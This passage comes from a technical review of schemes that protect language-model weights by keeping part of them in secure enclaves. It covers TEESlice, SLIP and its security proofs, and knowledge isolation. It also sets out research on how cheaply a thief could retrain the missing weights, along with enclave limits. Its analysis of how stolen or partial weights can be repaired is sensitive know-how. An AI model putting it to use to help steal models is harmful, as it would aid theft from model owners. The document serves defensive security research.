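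Using the benchmark's attack on TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues obtained surrogates that were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with about four times for the five earlier schemes. For the ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a multiple of 1.23 would put the surrogate less than 5 percentage points above the baseline. TEESlice also had less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes at the same level of security. Li and colleagues found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy.

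Besides these measurements, there is a general argument for TEESlice. The black-box baseline already includes everything a thief can get from public sources, and the backbone is one of those sources. Exposing it therefore reveals little beyond which public model the owner chose. Experiments can test only known attacks, but this reasoning also applies to future ones.

TEESlice's guarantee fails, however, if private data change the backbone. An owner might fine-tune the backbone slightly to improve accuracy. The exposed weights would then differ from the public ones only where private training had changed them, so the differences would contain what the model had learned. TEESlice also needs cryptographic protection for the data that pass between the slices and the GPU, because those data depend on the private weights.

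For language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a small low-rank addition ABᵀ. TEESlice keeps A and B in the enclave and gives the GPU only W, which is public. A low-rank mask uses the same formula, but the GPU holds the sum W + ABᵀ, which contains the private weights. Li and colleagues report the same level of protection as when the whole language model runs inside the enclave.

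TEESlice protects only what the slices add, which suits a firm that has adapted a public model to its own data, because the adaptation is the only part of the model the firm owns. A company that trained its model from scratch has no public backbone to expose. If it built on someone else's public model instead, the slices would have to supply the whole difference in ability between that model and the company's own, and they might no longer be small.

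### How SLIP divides a finished model

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a finished model between a trusted machine, such as an enclave or a company's own server, and an untrusted one, such as a customer's laptop. The scheme does not need a public backbone.

The division uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, called components. Each component responds to one direction in the input and produces output in one direction. Its singular value measures how strongly it responds. In symbols,

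W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. SLIP keeps the first k components secret and exposes the sum of the rest. A small matrix with singular values 10 and 2 shows the effect.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W, the true weights | (6, 4) | (4, 6) |
| Largest component, kept secret | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Remaining component, exposed | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

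For the input (1, 2), the true output is (14, 16). The secret component contributes (15, 15), and the exposed component contributes only (−1, 1).

Keeping the largest components secret requires little computation on the trusted machine. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs can have 4,096 components, and Refael and colleagues found that hiding about 50 of them was enough. The trusted machine stores these as separate directions and needs about 410,000 multiplications per input vector, or 2.4 per cent of the 16.8 million needed for the full matrix.

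Refael and colleagues chose the largest components because singular values fall off steeply in the important layers of the models they examined, which they took as a sign that a few components hold most of the information. In GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama2-7B, they removed fewer than ten components from a single layer in one block. For some types of layer, this raised perplexity from around 10 into the thousands. Skipping whole blocks did the most harm near the start of the model and somewhat less near the end, so they concentrated the secret components near both ends.

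These tests measure damage, and the broken schemes passed such tests too. Refael and colleagues show that hiding the wrong number of components can make the secret easy to find. The components are all at right angles to each other, so if only one is missing, the others determine its direction. SLIP therefore hides at least two. The argument that this is enough covers only recovery by linear algebra from the exposed matrix alone. It does not cover a thief who has a public base model. Such thieves have defeated masked schemes in which the exposed copy differs from the original by a low-rank matrix, as it does in SLIP.

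### The masked exchange

If the untrusted machine had enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs, it could calculate the secret weights. SLIP therefore hides the data with random noise, using the same mask, offload and restore pattern as earlier schemes.

With the matrices above, the trusted machine might choose the noise (5, 3) in advance. It multiplies this by the exposed matrix and stores the result, (2, −2). When the input (1, 2) arrives, the calculation runs as follows:

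1. The trusted machine adds the noise and sends (6, 5).
2. The untrusted machine multiplies this by the exposed matrix and returns (1, −1).
3. The trusted machine subtracts (2, −2), which leaves (−1, 1).
4. It adds its own share, (15, 15), and obtains the correct output, (14, 16).

The trusted machine then applies the non-linear step and adds new noise before sending anything for the next layer.

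Ordinary addition would still leak some information, since a very large sum suggests a large input. SLIP therefore uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, a hidden 7 plus a random 6 gives 3. Every random digit is equally likely, so every result is equally likely whatever the hidden digit was. The message therefore contains no information about the input, as long as the trusted machine never reuses the noise.

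SLIP generates fresh noise and computes its effects in advance, so that users don't have to wait for the extra multiplications. In an example modelled on Llama2, Refael and colleagues protect 70 of 224 matrices. The trusted machine performs only 1.5 per cent of the operations while the user waits, but preparing fresh noise for each token would add work equal to about 31 per cent of the model's matrix multiplications for that token. A company could do this work at quiet times, but it would still need trusted hardware.

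The example's timings appear to assume a shortcut in which the trusted machine mixes its noise from 50 sampled vectors. Saini and colleagues exploited this kind of reuse of prepared noise to attack a different scheme. The proof of secrecy assumes completely fresh noise, so it wouldn't cover a version that reused the same 50 vectors.

Refael and colleagues calculate that the total delay would be 222 milliseconds, including 150 for computing on the customer's device and 71 for moving data. The figure for moving data looks far too low. Their example has 141 transfers, each with 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of 32 tokens. Moving that data, about 74 megabytes in total, would take about 3 seconds at the stated 25 megabytes per second. An enclave in the same machine as the GPU would have a much faster connection, so the problem mainly affects the version that relies on a distant server.

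### SLIP's fine-tuning tests

Refael and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair the exposed copy. They divided Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, in five ways and included a version with random weights for comparison. They then fine-tuned each version with LoRA for ten passes over Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

Before fine-tuning, all the exposed copies performed no better than chance. Fine-tuning could repair them more easily as more of the model was exposed, but it failed in the configurations that exposed between 92 and 97.5 per cent of the model and kept the rest on the trusted machine.

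This is better evidence than a test of damage, but it comes from one model, one dataset and one method of fine-tuning that needs few resources. The simulated thief did not query the protected model and had no related public model to start from. Research on retraining damaged models suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of data and computing power, so these results are weak evidence about what a well-funded thief could do.

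### What SLIP-SEC defines and proves

In October 2025, a Microsoft team that included most of SLIP's designers published the theory behind SLIP in a separate paper. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) treats the division of the model and the exchange between the machines as two problems and defines success separately for each.

A division is *safe* if the exposed part gives a thief no real advantage. Formally, if a thief with the exposed part and the model's answers can build a surrogate with a certain average error, a thief with only the answers (the black-box baseline) could build one with nearly the same error.

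An exchange is *secure* if the untrusted machine learns nothing from it beyond the model's input, its output and the exposed part the machine already holds. To prove this, Jain and colleagues use a simulator, a standard tool in cryptography. The simulator receives only those three things and has to produce a fake record of the exchange. If nobody can tell the fake from a real record, the real messages reveal nothing beyond those three things.

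The simulator can replace every masked message with uniformly random numbers. Real masked messages are also uniformly random, so the simulated record looks the same as the real one. Jain and colleagues use this to prove that the exchange is secure however much computing power the untrusted machine has. Unlike the theoretical argument for ArrowCloak, their proof does not assume that any mathematical problem is hard.

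The 2024 proof assumed that the untrusted machine follows the rules and only records what it sees, but a thief who controls the machine could make it return false answers. The 2025 paper adds a check for such answers, based on a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The trusted machine picks a secret matrix Z with k rows of random numbers and calculates V = ZM in advance, where M is the exposed matrix. When it sends x and receives y, it checks whether Zy equals Vx.

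The check always accepts a correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability 1/pᵏ, where p is the number of values the wrap-around arithmetic allows and k is the number of rows. Over L layers, the chance of accepting any wrong answer is at most L/pᵏ. With 2 billion possible values, two rows and 224 layers, this is less than one in 10¹⁶. The check never leaves the trusted machine, so SLIP avoids the weakness that Saini and colleagues found in SOTER and TSQP, where an attacker could recognise the test inputs.

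### Why a secure exchange can protect nothing

The proof shows that the exchange leaks nothing beyond the exposed part and the outputs, but it does not show that the exposed part is useless to an attacker.

If an owner puts zeros in the secret matrix and exposes all of W, the untrusted machine has the whole model. The exchange is still perfectly secure in Jain and colleagues' sense, because its messages reveal nothing that the machine doesn't already have.

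At the other extreme, a fully random mask would certainly make the exposed part useless, but it would save the trusted machine no work.

SLIP's useful settings lie between these extremes, and nobody has proved that any of them is safe. In the 2024 paper, Refael and colleagues only hypothesize that every large language model can be divided safely. Jain and colleagues call singular value decomposition a heuristic and rely on the earlier paper for evidence. Most of the support for SLIP's safety, the claim that matters most to a model's owner, therefore comes from the fine-tuning tests on Phi-2. The argument for TEESlice's safety is stronger, because a backbone that the thief can already download adds almost nothing to the baseline.

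The definition of safety is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares how good the two thieves' surrogates are but not how much computation they took to train. Both thieves are allowed any amount of time that grows no faster than a polynomial (a fixed power) of the number of weights, as is usual in cryptography. If a thief with only the answers could eventually train an equally good model using an enormous amount of computation, a division could count as safe even though the exposed part reduced the work to an afternoon. Jain and colleagues mention a more practical standard in a footnote, under which an attack is efficient if it takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but their formal definition does not use it.

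Even the proof about the exchange covers less than a working language model:

- **Every layer must take part.** In the 2024 version, SLIP protects only selected layers, and the untrusted machine receives unmasked data for the others. The 2025 theorem assumes that all layers go through the exchange. Apart from the first layer, preparing the noise then takes as much multiplication as running the model.
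- **The theorem concerns simple networks.** It covers networks that alternate matrix multiplications with non-linear steps. Jain and colleagues say the method also applies to other layers of this form, but attention multiplies data by other data. Refael and colleagues describe an exchange for attention without a separate proof.
- **The numbers must be whole.** The masks are perfect only in wrap-around arithmetic, while singular value decomposition produces fractions and GPUs usually run models with decimal numbers. The owner has to round the weights and allow a range large enough for every result.
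- **The trusted machine must be perfect.** Jain and colleagues exclude side channels, weak random numbers and network flaws from the proof, and present SLIP as a complement to confidential hardware.

The proof is correct under these conditions, so a company that accepted them all could be confident that the exchange was not the weak point. It would still have to rely on experiments to judge what a thief could do with the exposed part of the model.

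### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

TEESlice works because private data never affect the exposed weights. Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from language models have developed similar ways to limit which weights certain data affect while training a model from scratch. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights, and most examples change weights throughout the model. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, blocks some of these changes so that chosen examples mainly affect chosen weights. The developer can later delete those weights to remove most of the knowledge learned from those examples.

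Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the result selective gradient masking. They reserve a small group of weights for the knowledge they want to isolate and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the chosen subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the remaining text, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
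- Text without a confident label trains the whole model as usual.

Their larger experiment isolated knowledge of biology in a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for it. They then deleted these weights and measured how long the model took to relearn biology to the level of an ordinarily trained model.

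| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Removing biology articles before training | 325 | 85 million |
| Also removing medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning it therefore took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original training had used. This is encouraging for split storage because it suggests that the remaining weights contained little that would help a thief recover the deleted part. But a thief with plenty of biology text could still recover it.

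The method also tolerates imperfect labels. In a model with 64 million weights that learned English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. The weights that remained after deletion had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 0.5 to 2 per cent of that unlabelled text. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The models learned everything else more slowly, as if 5 or 6 per cent of the computing power had been wasted. Shilov and colleagues call their work a proof of concept because their models were so small.

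In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled up the approach to models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They add a small separate module for each sensitive subject and switch off the modules each user should not have. An 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. Without a module, the model resisted relearning that module's subject about as well as a model never trained on it, and much better than a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning.

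The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with substantially more data or computing power to recover part of the ability. Their training also breaks the rule TEESlice depends on. In the 800-million-weight model, half of the batches of sensitive text also changed the shared weights. This probably makes the modules work better, but the shared weights have then learned something from the sensitive text.

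Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from already trained mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion weights. Its method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the model to use them for a dangerous subject. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light form of ordinary unlearning to the remaining model.

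The table shows scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge on which guessing gives 25 per cent. The last two columns give scores after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without life-science material.

| Model | Original | New experts removed | After unlearning as well | Trained with experts attached, then removed | Trained without the experts |
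|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the result of 42.8 per cent for Qwen3.5, which applies when a developer keeps the experts attached during further training so that they absorb whatever the model learns about the subject. A thief would not have the experts, so the last column is more relevant. There, Qwen3.5 recovered to 63.0 per cent, even though the training text avoided biology. With ordinary unlearning alone, it recovered to 78.8 per cent, so moving the knowledge helped. But the scores after removing only the new experts show that much of the knowledge had stayed in the original weights.

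Moving knowledge after training is therefore much less complete than steering it from the start, although REX works on far larger models. The results also differ because Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, while Jin and colleagues used exam questions.

All three methods aim to leave a good general model behind. Qwen3.5 without the new experts scored 77.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.4 for the original. A thief who stole the remaining weights would have most of what the developer had spent money on. Keeping the removed weights secret could keep a particular dangerous ability from the thief, but it wouldn't achieve the aim of split storage, which is to make the stolen model useless.

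The researchers also deleted or switched off the weights in these experiments. They did not test a setup where an enclave keeps computing with those weights and exchanges data with the rest of the model on a GPU that an intruder can read. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

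## Replacing missing weights by further training

An attacker who cannot discover the secret weights can try to train new ones. The relearning tests on dangerous knowledge measured how much text a model needed to relearn one subject. Premise 3 requires the same measurement for everything a model can do. Most of the evidence comes from research on making language models cheaper to run, rather than on theft. Researchers cut large parts out of the models, then trained the remainder until it worked again.

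### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the data and computation needed to bring an incomplete or damaged model back to a given level of performance, compared with training a model to that level from scratch. For a level of performance p, it is the ratio

R(p) = (training needed to reach p from the exposed copy) / (training needed to reach p from random weights)

A ratio near 1 means that the exposed copy is useless as a starting point, while a ratio near 0 means that the secret weights protect almost nothing. For models of the same size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so counting tokens is usually enough to estimate the ratio.

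Recovery cost measures how much training an attacker needs to bring an incomplete copy up to a given quality. For an attacker with a large budget, this is more useful than a comparison with the black-box baseline, which measures how good a surrogate becomes when the attacker's data is fixed. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If the ratio of recovery cost to original training cost were 0.01, repairing an incomplete copy would cost about $800,000. At a ratio of 0.5, it would cost $39 million, which a state could still afford, though it might then prefer to train its own model.

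The weights a thief already has make the missing ones easier to replace, because they limit what the missing ones can be. In the small layer used earlier to explain split storage, the true weights are (2, 1) and (0, 3). If a thief knows every weight except the 1, and also knows that the input (1, 1) should give (2, 4), then the second output gives 1×w + 1×3 = 4, so the missing weight w must be 1. A thief who knew none of the weights would have two equations for four unknowns and would need another example.

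In a real network, a thief rarely sees the correct output of an individual layer, and training adjusts weights gradually instead of solving for them. The weights the thief has still help in a similar way. The layers before the missing weights produce useful inputs, and the layers after them turn suitable inputs into good answers, so training mainly has to connect the two. When training starts from random weights, each layer has to learn from signals that pass through other layers whose weights are also wrong.

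### Language models with half their layers missing

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole layers from seven public models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. Since each layer only adds to what it received, the final result is a sum:

final result = input + contribution of layer 1 + contribution of layer 2 + …

Each layer computes a term from the running total and adds it, so removing a layer deletes its term and changes the later ones. If a layer hardly changes the total, the model can often do without it. The researchers removed the block of neighbouring layers that changed the total least, which was usually deep in the model. They then repaired the model by training it further on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, using a single GPU.

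As layers were removed, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed almost level and then fell abruptly to chance. They fell once 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models.

When the researchers chose carefully which layers to remove, repair raised these scores only a little. It helped much more when they simply removed the deepest layers except the last. Llama-2-70B then scored close to chance with fairly few layers missing, but after repair it did about as well as the carefully cut version. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the extra training fixed the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut and did not teach the model new facts.

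Other abilities suffered more. Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as any layers were missing, even after repair. A thief who checked only MMLU would therefore overestimate what the repaired model could do. The repair training was very light, so these results don't show how much reasoning ability longer training could restore.

NVIDIA's Minitron project used several hundred times as many tokens. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut the 15.6-billion-weight Nemotron-4 to 8.3 billion weights by removing the parts that contributed least. They retrained the remainder on 94 billion tokens, about 1.2 per cent of the 8 trillion used to train the original. The table also includes an older NVIDIA model of similar size, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens.

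| Test | Nemotron-4, complete | Minitron, cut and retrained | Older model, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.6% | 63.8% | 54.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.6% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4% | 31.6% | 20.7% |

With about half its weights removed, the model came within 4 points of the original on these four tests, and it beat a model that had received 40 times as much training. Some of that lead may come from better data, since the model it beat was from an earlier generation. In a shorter, more direct comparison, cut versions of Nemotron-4 had a perplexity of about 8 after 1.8 billion tokens, while a model that started from random weights was still at about 52.

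The Minitron researchers still had the complete model, and they trained the smaller one to reproduce its probabilities for every token. This gave them a large advantage over a thief with an incomplete copy, who would have to train on whatever the company's interface returns, or on ordinary text. NVIDIA also had its own carefully selected training data.

A follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B. It again took 94 billion tokens to produce good models of half the size, compared with 15 trillion for the original. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that such retraining takes between 2.3 and 7.5 days on about 256 data-centre GPUs, using 194 billion tokens, including a stage that adapts the teacher to the new data. Its more specific estimates of 120 and 140 hours correspond to roughly 31,000 and 36,000 GPU-hours, which a well-funded company or state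 could easily afford. A larger model would need more computation for each token.

### Repair compared with a fresh start

The Minitron results don't show how much the surviving weights contributed and how much the new training did. To separate the two, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pruned Llama-3.1-8B by six methods, retrained what was left, and trained models of the same shape from random weights on the same text. They did not use the complete model as a teacher, so their tests are closer to the situation of a thief who has only some of the weights.

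The table shows average scores on eight multiple-choice tests after 16 of the model's 32 layers were removed. Random guessing would average about 34 per cent, and the complete model averages 74.0 per cent.

| Training tokens | Half the layers removed, then retrained | Same shape, from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.4% | about 34% |
| 10 billion | 61.9% | 49.8% |
| 30 billion | 64.1% | 55.5% |
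| 50 billion | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| 250 billion | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 billion | 69.2% | 67.3% |

(The 64.8 is the mean of the eight individual scores. The paper's own average for that row is 63.4, which doesn't match them.)

Before retraining, the cut model did little better than guessing. After 10 billion tokens of retraining, it had passed the level that a fresh model reached with 50 billion, so it needed less than a fifth as many tokens to reach that level. The fraction was larger for better performance. The fresh model reached 67.3 per cent with 500 billion tokens, and the retrained model passed that somewhere between 50 and 250 billion, a tenth to a half as many. No amount of retraining in the study restored the last 5 points. However, these models had permanently lost half their layers. A thief who knew the full architecture could add new layers where the old ones were missing, and might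 recover more of the performance.

The study also provides the best evidence that the damage from removing weights is a poor predictor of how much retraining is needed to recover. Xu and colleagues trained their own version of the 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 9.0 and its average score was 68.6 per cent. Narrowing all its layers removed about half of the weights, raised the perplexity to 36,761 and lowered the score to 33.5. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, the perplexity was back to 9.0 and the score was 66.3. A model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens had a perplexity of 11.2 and scored 59.9.

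Another method of cutting the same model did far less harm, leaving its score at 63.3 per cent. The same retraining raised that to 65.9 per cent, slightly below the final score of the model that the other method had nearly ruined.

How much the surviving weights were worth depended on what was missing. With whole layers removed, the advantage over a fresh start after 50 billion tokens shrank quickly:

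| Layers left, out of 32 | Advantage over a fresh model |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3.7 points |
| 8 | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 0.7 points |
| 2 | −0.2 points |

This is somewhat reassuring for a defender, because the exposed part of a model can be nearly useless as a starting point. But if a scheme hid 24 of 32 layers, the enclave would have to do most of the computation. The retrained model also kept much more of its advantage when the researchers narrowed the layers instead of removing them. With more than four fifths of the weights gone, it was still 5.1 points ahead of a model trained from scratch, so the paper's general statement that the benefit nearly vanishes at this level is true only for removing layers.

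The surviving weights stayed useful longest when the researchers removed individual weights scattered through the model. A model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, as many as the original training and the repair combined, matched or overtook models that had lost whole layers, but stayed about 1 point behind models that had lost half their weights individually. The difference is small and each result comes from a single run. It is still a bad sign for schemes that hide scattered weights, such as Magnitude and NNSplitter, because the weights they leave exposed are the kind that stayed useful longest.

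### How little of the detail a model needs

Cutting a model removes some weights and leaves the others exact. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, kept all the weights but stored them at very low precision, then trained the model to make up for the loss. By letting groups of weights share values, they reduced the average storage per weight from the usual 16 bits to as little as about half a bit, which shows how redundant the weights are.

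The table gives MMLU scores after the extra training, with the average number of bits per weight in brackets. The last column shows the effect of the same training on random weights.

| Model and extra training | Original | Mild reduction | Stronger | Strongest | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 56.5% | 55.5% (2.03) | 54.9% (1.15) | 48.4% (0.58) | 25.6% |
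| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 70.5% | 65.5% (3.01) | 61.2% (2.26) | 48.5% (1.5) | 27.4% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the small model had lost about 93 per cent of its stored data, yet after further training it scored 1.6 points below the original. That training amounted to about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training. A model given the same training from random weights stayed at chance on MMLU, 25 per cent, so the training text supplied almost none of the knowledge that MMLU measures. Nearly all of the compressed model's knowledge must have come from the rough weights.

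The recovery was less complete than the MMLU score suggests. On ordinary web text, the same model's perplexity rose from about 27 to 40. The larger model did worse than the small one, falling 22 points short of the original even though it kept more bits per weight (1.5 versus 1.15). It was trained on only a twentieth as many tokens, which may explain the difference, but Brown and colleagues changed both the model and the amount of training, so their results can't separate the two effects.

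They also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight. They based this figure on the average difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not test what the compressed model could do. A small average error is weak evidence that the model keeps its abilities, since changing a single super weight can wreck a language model while barely affecting the average over billions of weights.

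These results are evidence against any split-storage scheme that protects only the fine detail of the weights, because a short period of training can replace most of that detail. They are less relevant to a scheme that withholds some weights entirely, because the rough copy gave training an approximate starting value for every weight.

### Attempts at repair that failed

Some tests of protection schemes appear to show that missing weights are very hard to replace. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TaylorMLP, which rewrites some of a model's weights as the terms of a long mathematical series, so that users can run the model slowly without seeing the original numbers. To test whether users could do without the protected weights, the researchers replaced them with random ones and fine-tuned the model. In Mistral-7B, they replaced 1.05 billion weights, about a seventh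 of the model.

Fine-tuning did not repair the model. Its average accuracy on four sets of exam-style questions was 7.8 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent for the original. Phi-2's accuracy fell from 38.8 to 9.8 per cent with 210 million random weights.

The training data explain much of this. The simulated thief had only four question sets, which range from 2,000 to about 56,000 questions and total about 77,000, or one question for every 13,600 missing weights. If a question averages 100 tokens, the total is fewer than 8 million tokens. Gromov and colleagues used at least 20 times as many for a light repair, and Xu and colleagues used at least a thousand times as many. Exam questions also cover a narrow range of language, so they are a poor replacement for general text.

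The fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered 12 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU and 2 per cent on OpenBookQA. Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing would give about 25 per cent. A model that only lacked knowledge should do about as well as guessing, so something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring, and the scores can't be used to measure how hard the weights were to replace.

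A second test used distillation, with the complete Llama-3-8B as the teacher. The student's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 257, compared with 12.7 for the original, and for one prompt it only repeated a meaningless word. But Wang, Chuang and colleagues trained it just once on 35,600 web documents, which probably contain fewer than 50 million tokens. Their tests show that a customer with a small specialised dataset is unlikely to rebuild a billion missing weights. They are weak evidence about what a company or state could do with trillions of tokens of general text.

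Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, provide better evidence for the defender, because they withheld a part chosen so that its removal would do the most damage, and they tried several amounts of training data. Like SLIP, their scheme removes the largest components of each weight matrix. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and withheld the equivalent of about 0.2 per cent of the weights in its main network. They then fine-tuned the remainder, along with a copy of the model protected by NNSplitter.

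The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the pictures match their descriptions. The complete model scores 0.267.

| Training examples | LoREnc | NNSplitter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.118 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.267 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.251 |

Further training on 1,000 examples completely undid the damage from NNSplitter, but 100,000 examples did not undo the damage from LoREnc. When the secret part of a model is very small, the training needed to make up for it can therefore vary a great deal with how the owner chooses that part. SLIP's fine-tuning tests on Phi-2 also suggest this.

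Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that their scheme prevents meaningful recovery is stronger than the scores support. By 100,000 examples the model had regained about three quarters of the score it had lost, and it was still improving. The remaining gap may exaggerate what was missing, because the NNSplitter copy fell from 0.267 to 0.251 at 100,000 examples, which suggests that the largest training run was slightly harmful. Each run went through the data only once, and the researchers did not train a network from random weights for comparison. The test shows that the repair took more than 100,000 examples, but not what fraction of a full training run it would need.

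### Little information, fast recovery

Repair depends on what the surviving weights contain, so a designer might try to prove that they contain nothing useful. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing all information about an ability from the exposed weights does not guarantee that recovering it will take a long time. The paper measures information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another.

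Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight a that outputs a×x for an input x, where x is always 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. When a is zero, the model outputs 0 for every input, so its answers contain no information about the correct ones. But one training step can change a to 1, which makes every answer right. The correct answers are easy to learn because the model has kept its structure.

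The researchers also found that versions of a model that give identical answers but have different weights can relearn at very different speeds. In one run with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, one version needed 280 training steps to regain a deleted ability and another needed 25. They made a similar comparison with two public models of 6.9 billion weights, one of which had never seen text on certain dangerous subjects. As published, that model learned the missing material more slowly than the other and was about 10 points less accurate on the training questions after 293 steps. The gap closed or even reversed depending on which equivalent versions the researchers compared.

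The experiments are small. They use models of at most 160 million weights, except for the short runs on the 6.9-billion-weight models, which have three repetitions each. They also concern knowledge that developers removed or left out, whereas split storage withholds weights that the model still uses. Rosati and colleagues do not claim that recovery is always fast, and they accept that removing information can still be useful.

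The mathematical result needs no large experiment, however, and it rules out one defense of premise 3. Even a proof that the exposed weights contain no information about an ability would not guarantee that the ability would take much training to restore. That would also require proving a limit on how fast any feasible kind of training could restore it. The encouraging relearning times for selective gradient masking and modular pretraining therefore apply to the training methods the researchers tried, and another method might be faster.

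### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures how much training it would take to replace a small set of weights that the owner of a very large model withheld specifically because they are hard to replace by training. This is the measurement that matters most for frontier models.

The pruning studies tried to remove the parts that mattered least to the model's performance, which is the opposite of what a defender would do. Recovery took little training in those studies, but a thief would probably need more to replace a well-chosen secret. Wang, Chuang and colleagues chose TaylorMLP's protected weights so that their series would give accurate answers, not because the weights were hard to replace. LoREnc chose its secret to cause as much damage as possible, but the main network generated pictures and had fewer than a billion weights. TensorShield selected weights by how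 hard they were to replace, but only in image classifiers and against attackers with very little data.

A test to settle whether a thief can replace the missing weights by further training would give the simulated thief billions of tokens of general text and enough computing power to use them. It would compare the repaired model with a model trained from scratch, testing both on reasoning, programming and factual questions at several model sizes. The thief should also have any related public model, since surrogates that start from a public base model can need very little training.

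Larger models seem to tolerate losing layers or precision better than smaller ones. Gromov and colleagues found that the bigger Llama-2 models tolerated the loss of layers better than most of the smaller models they tested, and Brown and colleagues found that storing weights less precisely caused less error in larger models. If the trend continues, keeping a fixed percentage of the weights secret may protect a frontier model less well than a small one. But both findings concern layers or details that the researchers expected the model to do without, so they may not apply to weights that an owner keeps secret because the model can't do without them.

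## How far an enclave can be trusted, and the option of enclosing the whole model

Even weights that an attacker could not replace by training stay secret only as long as the enclave protects them (premise 4 of the argument). Since 2025, researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, some with equipment costing less than $1,000. Enclaves can now also include GPUs, so an owner can protect a whole model instead of a small part of it.

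### What manufacturers promise and what they exclude

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, lists three properties of enclaves: their memory is secret, they support remote attestation, and debugging tools do not work on them.

Server enclaves differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Protecting the whole virtual machine makes it easier to run existing AI software, but the owner has to trust all the code in it.

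Chip manufacturers don't promise to protect enclaves against every kind of attack. They don't guarantee that an enclave will keep running, since whoever controls the machine can switch it off. Intel makes developers responsible for preventing leaks through the pattern of a program's memory use. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks on the memory of their servers. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the aim of this technology as only making attacks uneconomic or impractical.

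### Leaks through memory use

Some attacks need control of the machine's software but no physical access. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from a neural network inside an SGX enclave. They assumed the attacker has full administrative control of the computer and knows the enclave's code and the network's architecture.

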